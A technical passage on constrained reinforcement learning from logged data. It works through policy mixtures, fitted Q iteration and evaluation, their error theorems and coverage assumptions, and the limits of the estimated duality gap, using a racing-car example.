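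Switching between policies over time can remove the need to randomise. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) showed that a round-robin policy is optimal for long-run average costs and a single limit. In the race, three slow laps for every fast one would average 0.25 without any randomness. For discounted costs, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proved that some optimal policy is deterministic from a certain step onward.

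### How many policies the mixture needs

With m limits, each policy is a point in m + 1 dimensions, and the optimum lies on the boundary of the convex hull of these points. A point on the boundary is a mixture of at most m + 1 corners, so the racing task, with two limits, needs at most three deterministic policies. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, credit this bound to Feinberg and Shwartz and strengthen it for finite problems by showing that one can order the policies so that each differs from the next in a single state. With one limit, such a problem therefore needs at most two policies, which differ in only one state, though their costs may still differ greatly if the choice in that state is important.

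The matching result for random actions is that some optimal policy randomises in at most m states. Ross proved it for long-run averages, Feinberg and Shwartz proved a version for discounted costs, and Altman's 1999 monograph covers the finite case. To see why it holds, one can write the constrained problem as a linear programme in the occupancies ν(x, a), with one flow equation for each state and one inequality for each limit. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints, which here is the number of states plus m. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one non-zero unknown, which leaves at most m for additional actions.

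States in the racing task are images, so a finite count of states means little. In *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) study problems with general state spaces that eventually end, under a condition that excludes policies that delay the end too long. They prove that a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy's expected totals on d criteria. A main cost and m limits make m + 1 criteria, so the mixture needs at most m + 2 policies, one more than the optimum needs.

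Le and colleagues' algorithm returns the uniform average of the policies from all rounds rather than looking for such a small mixture. With neural networks, each round can produce a slightly different policy, so after a thousand rounds the user may have to store a thousand networks when three might have been enough. Such mixtures remain common in theoretical work. For example, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) form each policy by mixing the answers from many rounds of multiplier updates.

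### What the limit promises to one person

A mixture meets its limit on average over draws, so one of its policies may break the limit every time it is drawn. If the optimum is a true mixture of two policies under one limit, one of them must exceed the limit, since otherwise the policy that does better on the main objective would be enough on its own. In the race, a quarter of episodes use a driver at four times the limit.

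A limit on the average constraint cost gives only weak protection against a bad policy in the mixture, just as it does against a bad single episode. If the limit is τ, a policy with weight α can have a constraint cost of up to τ/α, so one policy in a uniform mixture of 100 can reach 100 times the limit. Averages over a few draws are also unreliable. With the optimal mixture of the two drivers, the average over 20 races has about a 38% chance of exceeding the limit.

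None of this matters much for some limits, such as one on a fleet's total fuel use. One car's saving offsets another's excess, and drawing a new policy at random for each trip keeps the total close to its target.

A random mixture is harder to accept when the constraint cost is harm to a person. Suppose each episode is a patient's treatment, the constraint cost is the drug's toxicity, and the two policies are a harsh regimen and a mild one. There is a decent case for the mixture. Every patient has the same chance of getting the harsh regimen, so nobody is singled out beforehand, and the average outcome is better than if everyone got the mild one. Giving everyone the mild regimen also harms people, since it raises the main cost from 0.75 to 1. Deterministic policies aren't automatically fairer either, because they can harm the same kind of patient every time.

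But this defence requires a new draw for each patient. If a hospital draws once and uses the result for everyone, there is a one in four chance that all its patients get the harsh regimen. Even with separate draws, when a patient draws the harsh regimen, the doctor knows that this patient's expected toxicity is four times the limit. Another patient's toxicity of zero does not help this one. And if damage grows faster than the dose, giving a few people a large dose does more total harm than giving everyone a small one, even though the expected total dose is the same.

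*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises a related worry about accountability, using websites and self-driving cars as examples. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make the random draw reproducible, but an injured person still has no reason for its outcome. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, also consider mixtures undesirable for safety-critical uses, because any single policy in the mixture may violate the limits badly.

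Whether to accept a mixture depends on what the threshold is for. A mixture is the better solution if the threshold limits a shared total. But if the threshold is a protection owed to each person, an average over policy draws is the wrong constraint, and solving the problem more accurately won't fix that.

### Reducing the mixture to one policy or a few

The simplest alternative to the mixture is to pick the single member with the lowest estimated main cost among those whose estimated constraint cost meets the limit. In the race example, this selects the slow driver, with a main cost of 1 instead of the mixture's 0.75. Sometimes no member qualifies. Selecting by estimates also favours policies whose costs happen to be underestimated. If 100 policies all exceed the limit by half a standard error, and the errors are normally distributed, about 31 of them will appear to meet it. Adding a safety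 margin to the limit reduces this risk but raises the main cost further. The benchmarks discussed later test single policies, so they evaluate something closer to this approach than to the mixture in the theory.

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, keep the mixture but make it small. They work on classifiers, where the same game also yields a distribution over many models, and they consider thousands of deep networks too unwieldy to use. After the game ends, one solves a linear programme for new weights p_t on the policies already found:

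minimise Σ_t p_t C(π_t) subject to Σ_t p_t Gᵢ(π_t) ≤ τᵢ for every i, with p_t ≥ 0 and Σ_t p_t = 1.

By the same counting as before, some optimal solution has at most m + 1 non-zero weights. If the uniform mixture meets the limits, the programme's mixture has a main cost no higher, because uniform weights are among the options. In the 18-round run with the two drivers, the programme would raise the fast driver's weight from 4/18 to 1/4 and lower the main cost from 0.778 to the optimal 0.75. The programme needs little extra computation, because Le and colleagues' algorithm has already estimated every C(π_t) and Gᵢ(π_t).

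If the uniform mixture slightly exceeds a limit, the programme may have no solution. This can be fixed by allowing an excess, with a penalty of B per unit. The programme then minimises L_max directly, so the estimated duality gap cannot grow. However, it relies on the estimates even more than the uniform average does, because it puts all the weight on a few policies that look good. There are fewer policies to store, but the patient's treatment still depends on a random draw.

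*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, and so is even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits. The proof turns a map of N cities into a decision problem in which each state is a city and each action is a road. The traveller earns 1 for each departure from the home city. A deterministic traveller who returns home every N steps earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − γᴺ), and two limits can force the total to equal that value. A deterministic policy that meets both limits is then a round trip through every city exactly once, and finding such a trip is a well-known NP-hard problem. This is a worst-case result, so good deterministic policies may be easy to find in a particular problem, but they will still perform worse than the mixture whenever the optimum lies between corners.

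Another approach changes the constraint. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises every episode that exceeds the budget. Depending on the penalty, this corresponds to a limit on the worst share of episodes instead of the average. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues, described in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget runs out. Because the penalty enforces the limit, the problem becomes an ordinary one without a separate constraint, which a deterministic policy can solve by tracking its remaining budget. The learner can still use existing logs, because it can attach any starting budget to any record and calculate how that budget shrinks. The new limit is stricter, however.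 If the fast driver exceeds the budget in every race and nobody can change driving style halfway, only the slow driver is allowed.

### Carrying the multiplier into deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the continual switching between policies and use it. They train one policy π(x, λ) that takes the multipliers as an extra input and gives a best response for any values of them. The system keeps updating the multipliers in deployment. After each stretch of time, it measures the constraint and raises the multiplier if the result fell short of the requirement, or lowers it if there was slack. The multiplier therefore records the accumulated shortfall. In the race, this means playing the ten-round game on the track.

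The long-run averages provably meet every limit with probability 1, and the long-run reward is provably within ηB²/2 of the optimum. Here η is the step size and B is a bound on how far any step's constraint reward can be from its requirement. The proof assumes that some policy has slack in every limit and that each stretch of time gives an unbiased measurement of the current policy. In a simulation with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

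This guarantee is stronger than a mixture's because it applies to the run that actually happens, not to an average over hypothetical draws. It also needs only one network. But the system has to measure the constraint cost while it operates, and the guarantee applies to the long run. With γ = 0.99, most of a discounted sum comes from the first 100 steps, when the multipliers may still be far from useful values. And if one run covers many patients in turn, some of them still get the harsh regimen and others don't.

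### Methods whose last policy converges

Some newer methods change the game so that the latest policy itself approaches the solution, a property called last-iterate convergence. They usually add the policy's entropy, times a small weight w, to the objective, which rewards the policy for randomness. Each multiplier λ then has a single best response, which is random and changes smoothly with λ.

In the race, suppose the choice of driver is an action in the starting state. The best response now chooses the fast driver over the slow one with odds of exp((1 − λ)/w) to 1. With w = 0.1, a multiplier of 1.11 gives the fast driver a probability of 25%, so a single multiplier does produce the solution. However, this probability is sensitive to errors in the multiplier. At λ = 1 it is 50%, twice what the limit allows, and with w = 0.01 an error of 0.011 in the multiplier has the same effect. A larger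 w reduces this sensitivity, but in bigger problems it also makes the policy act randomly in states where there is no reason to.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) introduced two such methods, one with regularisation and one with "optimistic" gradient steps, which use a prediction of the opponent's next move. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the regularised method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy updates to come within ε of the optimum and the limit. The optimistic method needs only about log(1/ε) updates, but with constants that may be unbounded. Both guarantees apply to a single limit and assume every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. For the racing car, this would mean a race could begin from any image the camera might record, including one taken during a skid.

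Lu and colleagues drop that assumption and allow several limits. Their method alternates single policy and multiplier steps, starting each policy step from the previous policy. This works because the target changes little when the multipliers change. Given a good initial solution, the method needs about 1/ε^3.5 updates. A version that nearly solves the policy problem before each multiplier step needs about 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, for ε = 0.1 the first version needs about 3,200 updates and the second about 100, compared with a million for the regularised method from 2023. The final policy may still exceed a limit by an amount of order ε.

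A quadratic penalty on violations can also stop the oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one for limits that apply in every state. In the race, adding a multiple of (G − 0.25)² at λ = 1 makes the 25% mixture the only minimum. But the square of an expected sum doesn't split into per-step costs, so fitted Q iteration cannot minimise it the way it minimises c + λg.

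The solution is still random under all of these methods, but the randomness is in the choice of action in each state instead of in a draw at the start of the episode. The user therefore has one policy to store and examine, and that policy's own expected constraint cost is close to the limit. Lu and colleagues' main convergence rates assume exact Q values for the current policy at every step. With a fixed dataset those values are estimates, and their errors restrict how close the last policy can get to the solution.

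## Fitted Q iteration and fitted Q evaluation

So far, the policy player has found exact best responses and both players have known every cost. Neither is possible with only logged data. Le and colleagues replace the exact best response with fitted Q iteration (FQI), which Ernst and colleagues published in 2005. They replace the known costs with estimates from their own method, fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

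Both methods turn a sequential problem into a series of ordinary regressions. One regression isn't enough because the logs contain the cost of each step, but not the discounted cost of the steps that would follow under a policy nobody has run. The algorithms therefore start with a guess at this future cost and improve it with each regression.

### The two algorithms

Both algorithms start from an arbitrary function Q₀ in a class F, such as the functions a given neural network can represent. Each round k = 1, …, K has two steps.

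1. For each record i, compute a target yᵢ, which is the logged cost plus γ times the value of Qₖ₋₁ at the next state.
2. Let Qₖ be the function f in F with the smallest mean squared difference between f(xᵢ, aᵢ) and yᵢ.

They differ only in the action they assume at the next state:

FQI: yᵢ = cᵢ + γ min over a of Qₖ₋₁(x′ᵢ, a)

FQE: yᵢ = cᵢ + γ Qₖ₋₁(x′ᵢ, π(x′ᵢ))

For the next state, FQI uses the action that currently has the lowest estimated cost, while FQE uses the action that the evaluated policy π would take. Neither uses the action that the logged driver took next, so both can learn about one driver from the records of others. After the last iteration, FQI returns the policy that takes the action with the lowest Q_K in each state. FQE returns an estimated cost, the average of Q_K(x, π(x)) over starting states.

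FQI has already computed a Q function for each policy it produces, but the game still runs FQE on that policy because FQI works on the combined cost c + Σⱼ λⱼgⱼ, and the penalty player needs each constraint cost separately. FQI's values also tend to be too low because it takes a minimum over noisy estimates. For example, if all 12 actions in the racing task were equally good and their estimates had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate would be 1.6 below the truth on average. FQE avoids this bias because it takes no minimum, although it still evaluates a policy that FQI chose using the same records.

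### Three rounds by hand

Suppose a car is either on a straight or in a bend. Braking costs 4, coasting in a bend costs 12 because the car runs wide, and coasting on the straight costs nothing. The discount factor is 0.5, and the logs contain five records:

| State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | coast | 0 | straight |
| straight | coast | 0 | bend |
| straight | brake | 4 | straight |
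| bend | coast | 12 | straight |
| bend | brake | 4 | straight |

Let F contain every function of state and action, so the regression averages the targets for each state-action pair. Both algorithms start from Q₀ = 0, and FQE evaluates the policy of a driver who always coasts.

| Pair | FQE, rounds 1, 2, 3 | FQE limit | FQI, rounds 1, 2, 3 | FQI limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight, coast | 0, 3, 3.75 | 4.8 | 0, 1, 1.25 | 1.6 |
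| straight, brake | 4, 4, 5.5 | 6.4 | 4, 4, 4.5 | 4.8 |
| bend, coast | 12, 12, 13.5 | 14.4 | 12, 12, 12.5 | 12.8 |
| bend, brake | 4, 4, 5.5 | 6.4 | 4, 4, 4.5 | 4.8 |

The first round is the same for both, since the targets are the logged costs. They differ in round 2, on the record that goes from the straight into the bend. FQE computes its target as if the driver will coast in the bend, which gives 0.5 × 12 = 6. FQI computes its target as if the driver will brake there, which gives 0.5 × 4 = 2. The other record of coasting on the straight has a target of 0, so the averages are 3 for FQE and 1 for FQI.

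FQE's largest error over the four pairs falls from 14.4 to 4.8, 2.4 and 1.05 over three rounds. It at least halves each round because γ is 0.5. These errors are calculated assuming that coasting on the straight leads to a bend half the time, as it does in the logs. If the true probability is different, FQE converges to the wrong values.

### The runs in one round of the game

Each round of the full algorithm runs FQI twice to learn two policies, then runs FQE 2(m + 1) times to estimate the main cost and all m constraint costs of each policy. The mixture needs no separate run, because its estimated cost is the average of its members' estimates.

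Each run consists of K regressions, so a round of the game with m limits takes (2m + 4)K regressions. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 100 in a braking estimate takes about 460 iterations of FQE to fall below 1, even with perfect regressions. With two limits and K = 460, one round of the game takes about 3,700 regressions.

### How regression errors add up

Let T^π be the exact one-step update, which turns a function Q into c(x, a) + γE[Q(x′, π(x′))]. It leaves the true function Q^π unchanged. Let eₖ = T^πQₖ₋₁ − Qₖ be the error of regression k, and let P^π average a function over the next state and π's action there. Then

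Q^π − Qₖ = γP^π(Q^π − Qₖ₋₁) + eₖ,

and applying this K times gives

Q^π − Q_K = e_K + γP^π e_{K−1} + γ²(P^π)² e_{K−2} + … + γᴷ(P^π)ᴷ(Q^π − Q₀).

The last regression's error counts in full at the current state. The error from one round earlier is multiplied by γ and counts at the states π reaches one step later, and so on. If no regression error exceeds e anywhere, the sum is at most e/(1 − γ) plus what remains of the initial error. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 100e.

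Errors matter more in FQI because the car uses the estimates to choose its actions. Suppose Q_K is within e/(1 − γ) of the optimal Q function everywhere. The action with the lowest estimate may be worse than the best action by twice that amount. If this happens at every step, the total loss can reach 2e/(1 − γ)², or 20,000e with γ = 0.99. In the worst case, finding a good policy therefore requires much more accurate regressions than evaluating a given one.

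These bounds hold only if all K regressions succeed. Like Le and colleagues, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which uses FQE to infer rewards from observed behaviour, gives each regression a small share of the total allowed probability of failure. The shares add up, so the regressions need not be independent, and the required sample size depends on K only through its logarithm.

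### The error theorems

Theorem 4.2 of Le and colleagues bounds the error of FQE. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ γ^(1/2)/(1 − γ)^(3/2) · [√β_μ (2d_F^π + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) C̄/(1 − γ)^(1/2)],

if the number of records n is of order

(C̄⁴/ε²) · (log(K/δ) + dim_F log(C̄²/ε²) + log dim_F).

- ε is the regression error that comes from having finitely many records. Reducing it takes more data if the total discounted cost has a larger bound C̄ or if F has a larger pseudo-dimension dim_F, a measure of flexibility. For a common type of neural network with W weights and L layers, the pseudo-dimension is of order WL log W.
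- d_F^π is the inherent Bellman error. It measures how far the one-step update of a function in F can be from the nearest function in F, and more data does not reduce it.
- β_μ is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the places policies can go.
- The last term is what remains of the initial guess after K rounds.

Theorem 4.3 bounds how much worse FQI's policy π_K is than the best policy, whose cost is C*:

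|C* − C(π_K)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)³ · [√β_μ (2d_F + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) C̄].

Here d_F is the inherent Bellman error of the update that uses the next action with the lowest Q-value. The required number of records is of the same order.

With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the brackets is 995 for FQE and about 2 million for FQI. For a braking estimate to be within 1 of the truth, ε must be about 0.001, even with perfect coverage and no inherent Bellman error. The constants in the appendix imply that this requires more than 10¹⁹ records, and the racing dataset has about 94,000.

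The factor of 995 is partly due to a loose proof. The FQE bound uses a coverage coefficient designed for FQI, which Le and colleagues note is a stronger assumption than FQE needs. A coefficient suited to FQE would reduce the factor to about 100. Still, the theorems are mainly useful for identifying what the error depends on, and they do not provide usable error bars for a braking estimate.

### From 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε²

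Le and colleagues claim a better dependence on ε than earlier analyses, such as Munos and Szepesvári's from 2008. The required number of records grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴, so reducing the regression error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times. (The paper's introduction describes this as going from O(n⁴) to O(n²), but the exponents belong to 1/ε.)

Le and colleagues get the improvement by bounding the difference in squared error between a function in F and the best one. When the two functions are close, they have nearly the same error on each of the n records, so most of the noise cancels in the difference. This gives a squared error of order 1/n, up to logarithms, and a regression error of order n^(−1/2). A simpler argument bounds how far the average squared error on the records can be from its expectation, for all functions in F at once. That bound is of order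 1/√n, and taking the square root gives a regression error of order n^(−1/4).

The improvement comes with a factor of 2 on the inherent Bellman error in both theorems. If F is closed under the update, that error is zero and the factor has no effect. Otherwise the new bound can be worse than the old one for large n, because more data reduces ε but not the doubled term.

However, the proof has a gap because it treats Qₖ₋₁ as fixed when analysing regression k, although Qₖ₋₁ was fitted to the same records. Using new records in each round would fix this, but splitting the racing data among 460 rounds would leave about 200 records for each. A better fix is a bound that holds for every possible Qₖ₋₁ at once, which allows the same data to be used in every round. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) uses such a bound, citing work from 2022.

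### Concentrability

Regression keeps errors small on average over the logged states and actions, while the error formula weights them by where the policy goes. The concentrability coefficient connects the two. Let μ(x, a) be the frequency of a state and action in the data. For each number of steps m, β_μ(m) is the largest ratio between the probability that some sequence of policies reaches a pair (x, a) after m steps and μ(x, a). The coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios:

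β_μ = (1 − γ)² Σ_{m ≥ 1} m γ^(m−1) β_μ(m).

If some policy is certain to be in a hairpin at full speed after 30 steps, and only 1% of the records are from that situation, β_μ(30) is at least 100. The error bounds contain the square root of β_μ, so quadrupling β_μ doubles the effect of regression errors, and offsetting this takes about four times as many records.

Le and colleagues show that β_μ is at most LM if no policy visits any state more than L times as often as it appears in the data, and the logged drivers take every action with probability above 1/M in every state. By their definition, β_μ is finite in a problem with finitely many states and actions only if the data distribution gives positive probability to every state-action pair that some policy can reach, although they write that it is finite in all such problems. If the logged drivers never take the hairpin at full speed but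 some policy could, β_μ is infinite.

Even a finite coefficient can be impractically large. The standard example is the combination lock, a chain of states in which action R moves one state forward, action L returns to the start, and only the last state has a reward. Suppose the chain has 21 states and the logged policy picks L or R with equal probability. Reaching the end takes 20 correct choices in a row, so about one attempt in a million succeeds. A policy that always picks R succeeds every time, but without records of the last state, FQE can't estimate that policy's value and FQI can't learn that R is better. Each additional state doubles the number of attempts needed.

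The coefficient is defined over all policies, including ones nobody would want to use. Evaluating a single policy only requires the data to cover the states and actions that policy visits. But the game evaluates the policies FQI returns, which the designer does not know in advance. The pessimistic methods discussed later need less coverage because they avoid poorly covered actions.

### Bellman completeness

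A class F is realisable for π if it contains the true function Q^π. It is Bellman complete if the one-step update of every function in F is also in F, so that d_F^π is zero. Ordinary regression only requires the class to contain the function being estimated. FQE also requires F to contain the target of every round, which is computed from the previous round's inaccurate estimate of Q^π.

A two-state example in the style of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) shows how this goes wrong. All costs are zero, and from either state the system moves to state 2. F consists of the functions with value w in state 1 and 2w in state 2, for any number w. The true cost is zero, so w = 0 is exactly right. The data are unlimited and split evenly between the two states, so no policy visits a state more than twice as often as it appears in the data.

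If the current guess is w, the FQE target is 2γw in both states. No function in F except zero has the same value in both states, so the regression can't fit a nonzero target exactly. The least-squares solution is w′ = 1.2γw. With γ = 0.9, the guess grows by 8% per round, and after 100 rounds it is about 2,200 times as large as at the start.

Enlarging the function class F doesn't necessarily reduce the inherent Bellman error. Le and colleagues write that a sufficiently expressive F can generally make this error arbitrarily small, which is true if F can represent almost any function. But smaller additions can increase the error, because F must then also contain the Bellman updates of the new functions. Zhou and Qu (2023), in *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning*, warn that a slight increase in a class's capacity can destroy completeness.

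One usually can't check completeness either. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the inherent Bellman error cannot be estimated in general, and their combined guarantee assumes it is zero. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, suggests a partial test for linear classes, which fits value functions and checks whether their one-step errors on held-out records grow with the length of the task. The test uses data from a random policy, which a batch learner may not have.

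### Can another algorithm do without completeness?

The two-state example is a failure of FQE in particular, because any algorithm that checked the logged costs could detect that they are all zero. Lower bounds are more worrying, since they apply to every algorithm.

Wang, Foster and Kakade proved one of these bounds for classes that are linear in known features. As *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises it, the required amount of data can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if every policy's value function is linear in the features and the data cover all feature directions well. But covering all feature directions is a weaker requirement than concentrability, so the result left open whether realisability and concentrability together are enough.

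Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that they are not. In their examples, the number of records needed grows with the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. This happens even in tasks with only three steps, so errors accumulating over a long horizon are not the cause. The bound extends to policy evaluation, and it also holds when the data come from actual policies, in an example where the data put a lot of weight on low-probability states.

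*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) credits Xie and Jiang with showing that realisability is enough without completeness under a stronger coverage condition. Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, studies the cases between full completeness and the extreme violations used to prove the lower bounds. He considers completeness unlikely to hold in practice, so these intermediate cases are probably the relevant ones.

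Le and colleagues' logs consist of whole trajectories, but FQE treats them as separate transitions and ignores which ones belong to the same lap. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that whole trajectories can be enough to learn a policy under concentrability if every policy's Q function is linear in known features. It also cites an exponential lower bound for evaluation from whole trajectories when only the evaluated policy's Q function is linear.

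These lower bounds are all worst-case results, and FQE may work well on a particular problem even when the function class is incomplete. But low regression error on the logged data is not evidence that the constraint estimate is right, which is a problem when the constraint is a safety limit.

### Fixing FQE by reweighting the records

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the problem to a mismatch. The one-step update shrinks errors if we weight states and actions by how often the policy visits them, but the regression weights them by how often they appear in the data. The regression can therefore undo the shrinkage. Their solution is to multiply each record's squared error by the ratio of the policy's discounted visits to the data's frequency. The targets stay the same.

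In the two-state example, the policy moves to state 2 and stays there. If γ = 0.9 and the weights use the same discount, state 2 gets 95% of the total weight instead of 50%. Each round of regression then multiplies w by 0.912 instead of 1.08, so after 100 rounds w is about a ten-thousandth of its initial size.

van der Laan and Kallus prove that, with exact weights and this discount, the distance to the final answer shrinks by a factor of at least √γ per round. If F does not contain Q^π, the error of the final answer is at most 1/(1 − √γ) times that of the best approximation in F. That factor is about 20 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99.

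The new method doesn't contradict the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, because it makes another assumption. Its weights are unknown, so it needs a second class of functions that contains the true ratio, or nearly does. The data must also cover the states and actions the policy visits. The theory requires F to be convex, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size, including the ones in the racing experiments.

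In the game, each new policy would need its own weights, but all of its costs could share them. This would add two ratio estimates to each round. Other methods use density ratios to learn the policy itself.

### FQE against other estimators

Le and colleagues also tested FQE by itself. In each of their two domains, a small grid world and the racing simulator, they took one policy and estimated its constraint cost from random subsets containing 10% to 100% of the transitions, with 30 trials for each size. They compared FQE with per-decision importance sampling, which weights each step's cost separately using only the choices up to that step. They also compared it with a doubly robust estimator and a weighted version of that estimator, which normalises the importance weights.

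On the grid, FQE was about as good as the two doubly robust methods, and its estimate approached the true value as the subsets grew. On the racing task, it was clearly better than all three alternatives.

The racing task is especially hard for the competing estimators because the evaluated policy is deterministic and logged episodes last up to 469 steps. Importance weights soon drop to zero, and per-decision importance sampling typically returned an estimate of 0. This error is dangerous for a braking limit because it makes every policy appear to satisfy the limit. Le and colleagues tried replacing the policy with a slightly random version, but the errors remained large.

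The doubly robust methods relied on a poor model of the race. Le and colleagues compressed each image to 32 numbers and trained a recurrent network on a separate dataset to predict the next state. The network had difficulty predicting several steps ahead, so the test shows that FQE beats doubly robust estimators that use a bad simulator. Le and colleagues mention that a doubly robust estimator can also use FQE in place of the simulator, but they did not include that version in the comparison.

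Results for one policy per domain are also little evidence for a method that has to evaluate hundreds of policies during the game. The spread over trials understates the uncertainty because the subsets come from the same logs, and at 100% of the data, all 30 trials use identical records.

Voloshin et al. and Fu et al. later published broader benchmarks of off-policy evaluation. Van der Laan and Kallus, citing Voloshin et al., say FQE remains widely used because it is simple and works with standard supervised learning. Those are good reasons to try FQE, but they don't make its estimates trustworthy.

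### Confidence intervals

FQE returns a single estimate. If the braking limit is 20 and the estimate is 19, the designer needs to know whether the true value could be 25. The bound in the error theorem is far too loose to rule that out.

One way to put an interval around an FQE estimate is the bootstrap, which resamples the logged episodes with replacement, repeats FQE on each new sample and measures the spread of the estimates. This captures the noise from limited episodes, but not the error from an incomplete function class or from actions missing in the data. In the two-state example with unlimited data, every sample would give the same wrong answer, so the interval would be narrow but exclude the true value.

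Combining FQE with density ratios is more promising. Van der Laan and Kallus point out that a doubly robust estimator uses the data as efficiently as possible in large samples if both the Q function and the ratio are estimated well enough. *PERRY* (2025) builds intervals using additional synthetic trajectories. The intervals from its doubly robust version covered the true policy value in all the domains tested, while the plain learned-model baseline provided no interval.

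*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) instead builds intervals for the outcome of a single episode, which suits a limit on individual episodes better than a limit on the mean. The method combines k logged steps with an estimate of the outcome after those steps. Using more logged steps reduces the reliance on that estimate but makes it harder to correct for the change of policy, and in the experiments the intervals became wider than necessary.

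According to *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), nearly all methods for off-policy confidence intervals assume that the policy is known in advance. Intervals for an optimal policy learned from the data are especially hard to construct when several policies are equally good. The game tends to produce such ties, as with the drivers in the two-driver race.

*Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an interval for the optimal value that remains valid in large samples even when optimal actions tie. This could help estimate the lowest Lagrangian for given multipliers, but it doesn't show whether a limit is met. The tied drivers have the same Lagrangian, but only the slow one meets the limit. To check the limit, the designer still needs an interval for the constraint cost of the particular policies in the mixture, all of which FQI learned from the same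 logs.

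## What the estimated duality gap measures and what it misses

The game stops when two estimated Lagrangian values, an upper and a lower one, differ by at most the tolerance ω. If the costs and best responses were exact, a gap this small would come close to certifying that the returned mixture has low cost and satisfies its constraints. When they are estimated, the gap can be zero or even negative while the mixture violates its constraints.

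### The upper and lower values

After each round, the algorithm of Le and colleagues has estimated costs Ĉ(π̂) and Ĝᵢ(π̂) for the mixture π̂, which are averages over its members. The upper value adds the largest penalty that the cap B allows:

L̂_max = Ĉ(π̂) + B · max(0, largest Ĝᵢ(π̂) − τᵢ)

For the lower value, the algorithm runs FQI again at the averaged multipliers λ̂. This gives a test policy π̃, whose costs it estimates with FQE:

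L̂_min = Ĉ(π̃) + Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ (Ĝᵢ(π̃) − τᵢ)

After ten rounds of the two-driver game with B = 4, the mixture contains the fast driver twice and the slow driver eight times. Its main cost is 0.8 and its constraint cost is 0.2. The constraint cost is under the limit of 0.25, so there is no penalty and the upper value is 0.8. The ten multipliers average 1.327. The slow driver is the best response to this average, which gives a lower value of 1 − 0.25 × 1.327 = 0.668. The gap is therefore 0.132, which is above the threshold ω = 0.1, so the game continues.

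The mixture is better than this gap suggests. Its main cost is only 0.05 above the optimum of 0.75. The other 0.082 of the gap arises because the average multiplier is still above its optimal value of 1.

### What a small gap implies if the estimates are exact

Suppose the estimates are exact and π̃ is a true best response. A gap of at most ω then puts the mixture's main cost within ω of the optimum, as shown earlier. It also bounds the violation. Let v > 0 be the mixture's largest excess over a limit, so that the upper value is C(π̂) + Bv. The lower value is at most C(π) for any policy π that meets every limit, because such a policy pays no penalty. The gap is therefore at least C(π̂) + Bv − C(π), which gives

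v ≤ (C(π) − C(π̂) + ω)/B.

If main costs lie between −C̄ and C̄, the right-hand side is at most (2C̄ + ω)/B. Lemma C.2 of Le and colleagues gives a slightly looser bound, 2(C̄ + ω)/B, because its proof uses the stopping condition twice.

The lemma gives a weak bound for the two drivers. With C̄ = 1, B = 4 and ω = 0.1, it allows an excess of 0.55, more than twice the limit, and even with ω = 0 it allows 0.5. Lowering the bound further requires a larger cap, but the theoretical number of rounds grows with the square of the cap.

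One can derive a much better bound from the same game. Let Λ be the sum of the optimal multipliers. Exceeding every limit by at most v cannot save more than Λv in main cost, so C(π̂) is at least C(π*) − Λv and the gap is at least (B − Λ)v. If B is larger than Λ, this gives

v ≤ ω/(B − Λ).

In the race Λ is 1, so the excess is at most 0.033. A designer who doesn't know Λ can use the slack argument's upper bound on it, which was 4 for the race. With that bound, a cap of 8 guarantees that the excess is at most 0.025. A cap of 4 is large enough to leave the solution unchanged, but the same calculation then gives no guarantee, so a designer benefits from setting the cap well above the smallest safe value.

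### When the test policy is not the best response

The proof of Lemma C.2 takes the lower value to be the minimum of the estimated Lagrangian over all policies. The algorithm instead uses the estimated Lagrangian of the policy that FQI returns. If this is above the minimum by e, the reported gap is too small by e. This weakness and the next one can be derived from the algorithm's steps without an experiment.

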